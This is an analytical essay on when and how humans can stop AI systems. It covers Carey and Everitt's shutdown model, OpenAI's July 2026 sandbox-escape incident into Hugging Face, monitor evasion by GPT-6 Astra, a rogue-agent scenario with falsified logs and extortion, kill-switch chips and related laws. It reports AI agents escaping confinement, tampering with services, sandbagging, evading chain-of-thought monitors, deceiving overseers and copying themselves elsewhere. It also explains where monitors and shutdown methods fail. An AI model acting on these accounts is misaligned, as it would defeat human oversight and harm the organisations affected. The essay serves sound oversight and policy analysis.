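Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, and it can ignore a request to stop by opening a new chat window. Suppose half of users like the conversation. Continuing is worth +1 to them and −1 to everyone else, and shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate users and stops when asked will keep talking only to those who like the conversation. Its expected value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, the figure Carey and Everitt give. This chatbot meets all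 three conditions.

They compare it with a chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. If the manipulation makes the user ask for the opposite of what is good for them, the two effects cancel out, and this chatbot also stops exactly when it should. But if the user changes and now wants only to be obeyed, the manipulative chatbot still does the opposite of what it is told. Its expected value then falls to −1, whereas shutting it down would have been worth 0.

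Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable system never has a negative expected value for the human. When the observations favour shutdown, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, the human does at least as well as they would under shutdown. The expected value is therefore at least E[U₀], which is not negative because the system is cautious. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a kind of human control that the manipulative chatbot does not provide. Under this kind of control, the system must do at least as well as shutdown even if the human's values and behaviour change, as long as the human remains vigilant.

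Vigilance is the condition that depends on what the human knows, and a badly informed human can meet it while leaving a harmful system running. Suppose a system is worth +1 in nine cases out of ten and −5 in the tenth, and the user can't tell the cases apart. Continuing is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so a vigilant user doesn't have to ask for shutdown, even though the system then keeps running in every harmful case. If a display identified the harmful case, vigilance would require the user to request shutdown in that case, and the average would rise to 0.9. Carey and Everitt point out that someone with no information can still be vigilant by always asking for shutdown. Better information lets people be vigilant with fewer requests than that.

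If a single button halts the system in every state, then 𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true, so the human, H, knows *how* to halt it. To know *that now is the time*, H must also know that the system is unsafe (Kₕ unsafe), and the button doesn't provide that knowledge.

### What OpenAI's staff could see

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this account of what its staff noticed (times are in UTC):

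| Date | What staff saw | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of this |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which they traced to a test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal service failed, and signs of tampering with that service | Took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and resumed testing on 7 July |
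| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence of a link to Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

The agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, so the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came six days after that activity ended.

The decision on 27 June is the clearest case of not knowing when to pause. The on-call staff considered stopping the test, which suggests they could have, but decided they didn't need to. Part of the trouble was that different people held different information. A team had seen forbidden internet access in May, and those who handled the June alert had found the unauthorised channel. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), neither the channel nor its importance was apparent to the leaders responsible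 for the response on 5 July. In the terms used earlier for groups of overseers, the company may have had distributed knowledge that something was seriously wrong, but nobody pooled it.

OpenAI's knowledge of how to pause was also imperfect. After the alert on 19 July, staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, although they spent at least some of that time investigating. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July.

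OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, and over nine days before the alert of 19 July. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors with which it reviewed past runs, and it may have improved the monitors now in use the same way.

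### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new rule. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

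The monitoring covers all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For the newer Astra models, it covers every use that involves tools.

On 27 June, staff asked whether the evidence required them to stop, but under the new rule they would have to show that there was no need to stop. The alert that day was not a false alarm, so if it had counted as severe enough, the rule would have called for a pause two weeks before the breach. On 19 July, with an immediate page at 12:03, it would have called for a pause by 12:33 instead of 17:37.

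We can state the rule as a strategy. Take the states in which staff, H, have received a severe alert and spent 30 minutes investigating it. Call a state "safe" if the alert is false and "unsafe" if it is real. The strategy d is

d(q) = continue if Kₕ safe is true at q, and pause otherwise.

In all the states that H does not know to be safe, d prescribes the same action, "pause". It has three useful properties:

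1. It is uniform. If q ∼ₕ q′, H considers the same states possible in both, so Kₕ safe is true in both or in neither, and d(q) = d(q′).
2. It pauses in every unsafe state. Nobody in these models knows anything false, so Kₕ safe can't be true in an unsafe state.
3. No other uniform strategy that pauses in every unsafe state pauses in fewer states. If d pauses in q, then q looks to H like some unsafe state q′. Any strategy that pauses in every unsafe state must pause in q′, and if it is uniform it must also pause in q.

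Staff who want to pause less often without missing a real incident therefore have to find a way to see more. The alternative is to pause only when Kₕ unsafe is true. That rule is uniform too, and it never causes a needless pause. The two rules differ only when staff are still unsure after half an hour:

| What staff know after 30 minutes | Pause unless known to be safe | Pause only if known to be unsafe |
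|---|---|---|
| The alert is false | Continue | Continue |
| The alert may be real or false | Pause | Continue |
| The alert is real | Pause | Pause |

All this assumes that "pause" is one action that works in every state. On the dark panel with two switches it isn't, and an operator following a rule to pause by default would still need to know which switch to press. The rule therefore solves the problem of when to pause only for people who already know how to do it. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it is building tools that let responders halt tests across the company "quickly and conclusively". It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, which resembles the keep-alive signals in the next section. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

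#### Half an hour is sometimes too long

Under the rule, the pause may come up to an hour after the monitoring system detects something. If OpenAI's estimate for July is right, that would have been fast enough, with more than 23 hours to spare. Knight Capital's faulty trading lasted only about 45 minutes, so a pause on the same timetable could have come after it ended.

Staff could instead pause at once and investigate afterwards. They would lose up to half an hour of work for every false alarm but prevent up to half an hour of harm whenever the alarm was real. If the test can be resumed, pausing first seems better unless false alarms are very common or the harm builds up slowly.

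The rule for pausing also doesn't cover when to resume. Staff resumed testing on 7 July after fixing the weaknesses they knew about, and by 8 July agents had regained access to the internet. The natural counterpart would be a rule to resume only when Kₕ safe is true, which requires more than fixing every known fault. OpenAI has said it is writing clearer rules about who can approve a restart.

### What pausing by default costs

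Serious incidents are presumably rare, so even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 run in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and that the monitor flags 95% of these runs and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, it flags 95 bad ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of alerts are real. If staff can't clear any of the false alarms within half an hour, there are more than ten needless pauses for each justified one. Clearing nine out of ten in that time leaves about 100 needless pauses, or roughly one for each justified pause.

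Whether this is worth it depends on the stakes. Let a needless pause cost c, let ignoring a real incident cost d, and let p be the probability that the alert is real. Pausing has the lower expected cost if

(1 − p)c < pd.

With the numbers above and no further evidence, this means d must be more than about 10.5 times c. A vigilant human, in Carey and Everitt's sense, has to request shutdown only when this inequality holds. OpenAI's rule is stricter, because it calls for a pause even if staff are 99% sure that the alert is false. The theorem still applies, because it allows a vigilant human to request shutdown more often than necessary.

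However, OpenAI's rule puts more weight on caution, which suits training and testing much better than it would suit systems that other people rely on. Pausing a test loses time and perhaps some work, but nobody depends on the test. Carey and Everitt note that switching off an AI in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous. A rule that stopped such a system on a 1% suspicion would be reckless unless something else could take over.

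The monitoring also requires computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it monitors, with wide variation between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* calls this a fifth of the machine, but monitoring's share of the total is closer to a sixth (20 units out of 120).

OpenAI also paused some work for longer after the incident, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. These delays came from rebuilding its security and looking for more evidence of alignment, not from the 30-minute rule, but they suggest what staff might fear when deciding whether to pause. A rule set in advance that requires a pause makes that decision easier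 to defend.

### Can monitoring tell safe from unsafe?

The proof above assumes that an alert has occurred. Without one, the rule lets the activity continue, even in an unsafe state that the monitor has missed. Applying "pause unless known to be safe" when there is no alert would stop nearly everything, since staff rarely have proof that a run is safe. The rule therefore protects people only to the extent that the monitor's readings differ between safe and unsafe states.

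OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text a model produces in one step. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while reasoning. If the detectors catch 95% of bad runs and the investigators recognise 95% of those, the whole system catches about 90%.

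In July, reading the chain of thought would probably have worked well, because the agents were very explicit about what they were doing. The logs were mostly reliable too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors saw.

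Later models may not be as open. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring of this kind but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from the rival developer Anthropic, in which a model's written reasoning did not always reflect its real motives or goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

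Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing."

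These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so Astra may be able to evade the monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. A better-behaved model would receive fewer flags, but so would one whose misbehaviour is harder to spot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

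In the logics of ability, the evasion results are enough to settle the matter. If the AI can misbehave while the monitor stays quiet, there is an unsafe state that looks like the safe ones, and Kₕ safe is false in all of them. With probabilities, a quiet monitor is still good evidence that a run is safe, but a decline in its quality is hard to notice. Here are the 100,000 runs from before with a good monitor and a much worse one:

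| | Monitor catches 95% of bad runs | Monitor catches 50% of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,094 | 1,049 |
| Bad runs without an alert | 5 | 50 |

The number of missed incidents rises tenfold, while the number of alerts falls by only 4%. Staff who saw only the alerts would hardly notice the change. They could inspect random runs that raised no alert, but even with the worse monitor only about 1 in 2,000 of these contains an incident. Telling a model to evade the monitors, as OpenAI did, is a much more efficient way to find out what they miss, although a model may behave differently when it misbehaves without being told to.

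The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Even a working monitor may change what it measures, because an AI can adapt to what humans see, as in the off-switch game.

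Inspecting a model's internal activity could help if its written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026) makes this case for Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest model, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more of its thinking. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are more useful for raising extra alerts than for proving an alert false. Under OpenAI's rule, a worrying reading from such a tool could justify a pause, but a reassuring one should not be enough to cancel it.

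## Cutting the power when nobody knows where the system runs

OpenAI was able to stop its tests in July 2026 because they ran on computers it controlled. A government that wants to stop somebody else's system may have to find it first. Officials can't avoid this problem by cutting the power, because they need to know which building to cut off.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines how US authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It concludes that no federal or state official could do so both quickly and lawfully.

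### Six responses and why each may fail

In the paper's scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates login credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so its monitoring shows nothing. The developer can't intervene because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

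Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. If civilisation were at stake, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. If an agent could set itself up elsewhere before officials could detect it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably not stop it.

They treat a power cut as the last of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise. Their reasons why each response may fail can be sorted by whether officials lack knowledge, legal authority or physical power over the system. If having all the facts would remove the obstacle, officials lack knowledge. If it would not, but being able to lawfully order anyone in the country to act at once would, officials lack legal authority. If neither would remove it, officials lack physical power over the system.

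| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough | Knowledge |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds credentials that no human knows about | Knowledge |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure the developer doesn't control | Knowledge if the copies are hidden, otherwise authority |
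| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Mostly authority |
| 5. Force network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | Many private parties have to act, one missed connection spoils the attempt, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested | Authority and knowledge |
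| 6. Disconnect it from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad | Physical power |

Backup power is a serious obstacle. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. US emergency measures depend on data centres being able to do this. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to switch to their generators (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An order in October let a power distributor direct large customers to backup power (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Officials therefore have ways to get a data centre off the grid in an emergency, but these measures are meant to save electricity while the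 computers stay on.

A grid cut might still halt the system eventually if nobody refuelled the generators. Anyone who can enter the building can switch off the servers directly, but that is the fourth response, which requires a willing operator or a court order. Colgan and colleagues therefore think that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts, with the grid as "at best a weak backstop". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) points out that this route may be too slow, since the agent might copy itself elsewhere while officials wait for the order.

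A power cut becomes relevant only if the earlier responses fail. The paper gives four ways this could happen: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI has compromised the controls and monitors, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. The last is quite likely, because companies' published safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for an emergency response, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

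Colgan and colleagues reject treating these four failures as independent. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of happening, all four would happen together only once in 10,000 cases. But a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, and it would aim to do so. ATL rests on the same assumption, since it requires a strategy to work whatever the AI does.

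### A model with n sites

Suppose the system runs at one of n sites and stays there. Officials, H, can order a shutdown of any site, including its generators, and an order at the right site halts the system immediately. This is like the dark switch panel with n modes, except that H can still halt the system after a wrong order and may be able to give several orders at the same time.

As on that panel, each site has an order that works, but H doesn't know which order to give if H can give only one per step and considers several sites possible. If H can give any number of orders at once, 𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X halted is true, because H can shut down every site without knowing where the system is.

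H can leave out only the sites that H can rule out:

*H knows that shutting down a set of sites S will halt the system at once exactly when S contains every site H considers possible.*

If S includes every possible site, one of the orders must reach the system, but if S leaves out a possible site j, the system may be there and keep running. H can therefore leave the power on at each site that investigators rule out. When H can give all the orders at once, better information doesn't change whether H knows how to halt the system, but it reduces the number of other sites that lose power.

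The same set S is enough if the system has several copies, provided that H considers every site that holds one. If the system instead needs several sites to work together, a single cut might stop it, but officials couldn't count on that. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that the strongest systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug to pull.

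#### Searching one site at a time

H could shut down one site at a time, turning each back on if the attacks continue. If all n sites are equally likely to be running the system, this takes (n + 1)/2 attempts on average and n at most. With 100 sites and two days for each court order, the search would take 101 days on average. Requesting all 100 orders together would be faster, if a court would grant them with so little evidence about any particular site.

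This search is unreliable if the system can move, because it can return to a site that H has already checked. H can prevent this by keeping every checked site switched off, but the system may keep moving to unchecked sites until only one is left. In the worst case, H shuts down every site, which takes longer than shutting them all down at once.

#### What it costs to shut down everything

Suppose that shutting down one site costs c and that halting the system prevents harm worth d. If the system is at site i with probability pᵢ, it is worth including that site in a single round of shutdowns when

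pᵢd > c, that is, when pᵢ > c/d.

If, for illustration, c = $50 million and d = $1 billion, the threshold is 5%. With 100 equally likely sites, the probability for each is 1%, so H should leave them all on, since shutting them all down would cost $5 billion to prevent $1 billion of harm. If investigators narrow the list to ten equally likely sites, the probability for each rises to 10%, and H should shut down all ten for $500 million. A modest amount of evidence can therefore change the right decision from doing nothing to a large shutdown, even if nobody learns which site the system is running on.

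The calculation is too simple because it treats the costs as independent. When one data centre closes, others can take over some of its work, but not when they all close. Many people may also depend on the AI that officials are trying to stop. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that regulators require providers to have weaker, safer models ready to take over temporarily, much as hospitals must have backup power. This would lower c, making a broad shutdown easier to justify.

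More basically, H may not have a complete list of sites. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run an escaped system to be smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it. If the system may be at a site H has never heard of, or at one abroad that H can't reach, H doesn't know that shutting down every site on the list would work either. If the system is in fact at such a site, H lacks even the objective ability to halt it while it stays there.

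This resembles a distinction Gruetzemacher (2026) makes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* between incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" and those in which it is "impossible". For the second kind, he recommends investing early in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, has examined three possible ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world: shutting down the whole internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, and deploying specialised AI against it. The first two would also disrupt many systems unrelated to the AI.

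### Chips that stop unless they hear from someone

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests a design that would halt a system without anyone having to find it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Nitzberg's idea of building a *keep-alive signal* into every data centre chip. The authorities would send a message every minute, and a chip that didn't receive it would stop working.

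To halt the system, H stops sending the keep-alive signal. This one action works wherever the system runs, so 𝕂ₕ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤k halted is true with k equal to one minute. An AI could evade an ordinary stop order by cutting communications, but here that would block the keep-alive signal and shut the system down.

| What the AI can do | Ordinary stop order | Keep-alive signal |
|---|---|---|
| Hide where it runs | H must send the order to every possible site | Works, but stops innocent chips too |
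| Block messages | Fails | Still works |
| Forge messages from the authorities | Works if a forged message can't cancel it | Fails |

The first row shows that the signal doesn't really solve the location problem. If all chips share one signal, withholding it shuts down every site, with all the harms described above. If each chip or customer has a separate signal, H can spare those not involved, but only if H knows which chips the system is using.

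A compromise is to withhold the signal from half the sites. If the attacks stop, the system was in that half, and if they continue, it is in the other. Repeating this with ever smaller groups finds one site among 100 in at most seven rounds, which might take minutes instead of months. But this only works if the system stays at one site and doesn't try to mislead the searchers. A system that noticed the search could pause its attacks, and officials would wrongly conclude that they had halted it.

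The design also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. A year has 525,600 minutes, so if each message has an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, a chip that stops after a single missed message has a 41% chance of stopping by accident at least once a year. Engineers could have the chip stop only after three missed messages in a row, which would make accidental shutdowns extremely rare but delay a real one to about three minutes.

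Forgery is the greater danger. The messages would need digital signatures, and an AI that stole the signing key could keep itself running. Human attackers could also shut down hospitals' computers by blocking the signal. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues more generally that building kill switches into AI systems would itself create a danger. This objection seems to apply especially to a single signal that all chips depend on.

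Chips without the mechanism would keep running, including those already in use and any made by countries or companies that didn't take part. Nitzberg himself calls an AI kill switch "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

The signal would also not help anyone know when to stop a system. Nobody can review the evidence every minute, so a computer would have to send the messages, and the chips would keep running by default until a human intervened. An agent that deceived its monitors, like the one in the Brown scenario, would keep receiving the signal. A daily message that required a human's approval would be closer to pausing by default, but it would take up to a day to stop a system.

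### What the law requires

A law could require that a method of stopping an AI system exists, that particular people know how to use it, or that they rehearse it. The first comes closest to objective ability and the second to subjective ability. Rehearsal is a way to find out whether people have the knowledge they are supposed to have. This table applies the three tests to a bill in the US Congress, a rejected approach in Britain and the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act:

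| Measure | Must a stopping method exist? | Must particular people know it? | Must they rehearse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes | No | No |
| British "last-resort" amendment (proposed) | Yes | Not explicitly | Yes |
| British government's position, September 2026 | No new requirement | No new requirement | No new requirement |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, to some extent | No |

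#### The US bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* is a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Lieu introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, and it was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* links the bill to the break-in at Hugging Face, although a draft already existed on 13 July, a week before OpenAI found evidence of that connection.

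The bill would make large AI companies "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers companies that offer AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

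A supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The bill would address this, but a company could claim to have the "technical capability" even if nobody there knows which switch to press. A strict regulator could reply that a company without that knowledge lacks the capability. The bill allows both readings because it doesn't require companies to name responsible staff, train them or hold drills. The department would have to write detailed rules, which might fill the gap, and the penalties give companies a good reason to find out how their controls work.

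After a shutdown order, the government would check compliance through audits and inspections. By then, a company that misunderstood its own controls would already have failed to use them in an emergency.

The bill would also do little in the Brown scenario. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent probably earns too little from AI for the bill to apply to it. The bill might cover the developer, but it doesn't make clear whether the developer must keep control over copies that a customer has adapted and runs on other hardware. It also doesn't require anyone to record where copies run.

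Even the Hugging Face incident might not count, because the bill excludes events that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's computers was no longer part of the test, but the bill's wording is unclear on this point.

#### The British amendment and the government's refusal

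A British proposal goes further on emergency rehearsals. In June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward an amendment to a cyber security bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that AI was contributing to a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, provide secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. Officials could also gain the power to close premises and turn systems off themselves, which would avoid much of the legal obstacle that Colgan and colleagues describe in the US.

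The exercises would test whether a data centre could receive a direction safely and carry it out, which would reveal an unreachable operator or a broken switch. But if the minister's direction names the data centre, the exercise begins after somebody has located the system. Every data centre in the country could pass while the government still didn't know which one to call. To rehearse the whole process, officials would have to start with a report from a victim, such as a hospital, and trace the attack to a building. This would also show whether the victim, the deployer and the data centre could pool their information in time.

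According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the Commons finished with the bill on 16 June, and Lords committee sittings followed on 1 and 3 September. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a last-resort power in the Lords too, TechRadar reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

The government rejected the calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported on 14 September in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US'*. The objection in that headline is partly right, because a British power to shut down British data centres can't halt a system that runs in America. In the n-site model, that power covers only some of the possible sites. But it would still work against a system running in Britain, and it could protect British services from an attack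 launched from there.

The government did not rule out all new powers. A week earlier, it had declined to support a separate bill by Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was "exploring" more targeted action (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

Amendments to the cyber security bill in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers order essential services to remove or disable a supplier's products on national security grounds. Ministers might be able to use this power to make an electricity company disconnect an AI service. But each direction has to specify the supplier and the product, and allow a reasonable time to comply. The power would protect the customer without necessarily halting the system, and it includes no general duty to prepare or rehearse a shutdown.

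#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 comes closest to requiring that somebody knows how to stop a system. Providers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

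The same people need to be able to stop the system and to understand it, so the dark panel would be hard to defend under Article 14. A single button that works in every mode would meet this part of the requirement.

Article 14 doesn't guarantee full subjective ability, because an overseer can understand a system's general limitations without knowing which control will work at a given moment. Its requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and it doesn't prescribe drills. An overseer could therefore complete the training and discover only in an emergency that the stop procedure depends on something the monitor doesn't show.

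Under the Act's original timetable, these rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Anyone who relies on Article 14 should check the current text for the date that applies to their system.

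Article 14 also covers only uses the Act classifies as high-risk. General-purpose models have separate rules, and an agent for commercial cyber operations like the one in the Brown scenario might well fall outside the high-risk category. If it did count as high-risk, the firm would need a trained overseer with a stop button, but that person would be looking at the agent's falsified logs and see no reason to press it.
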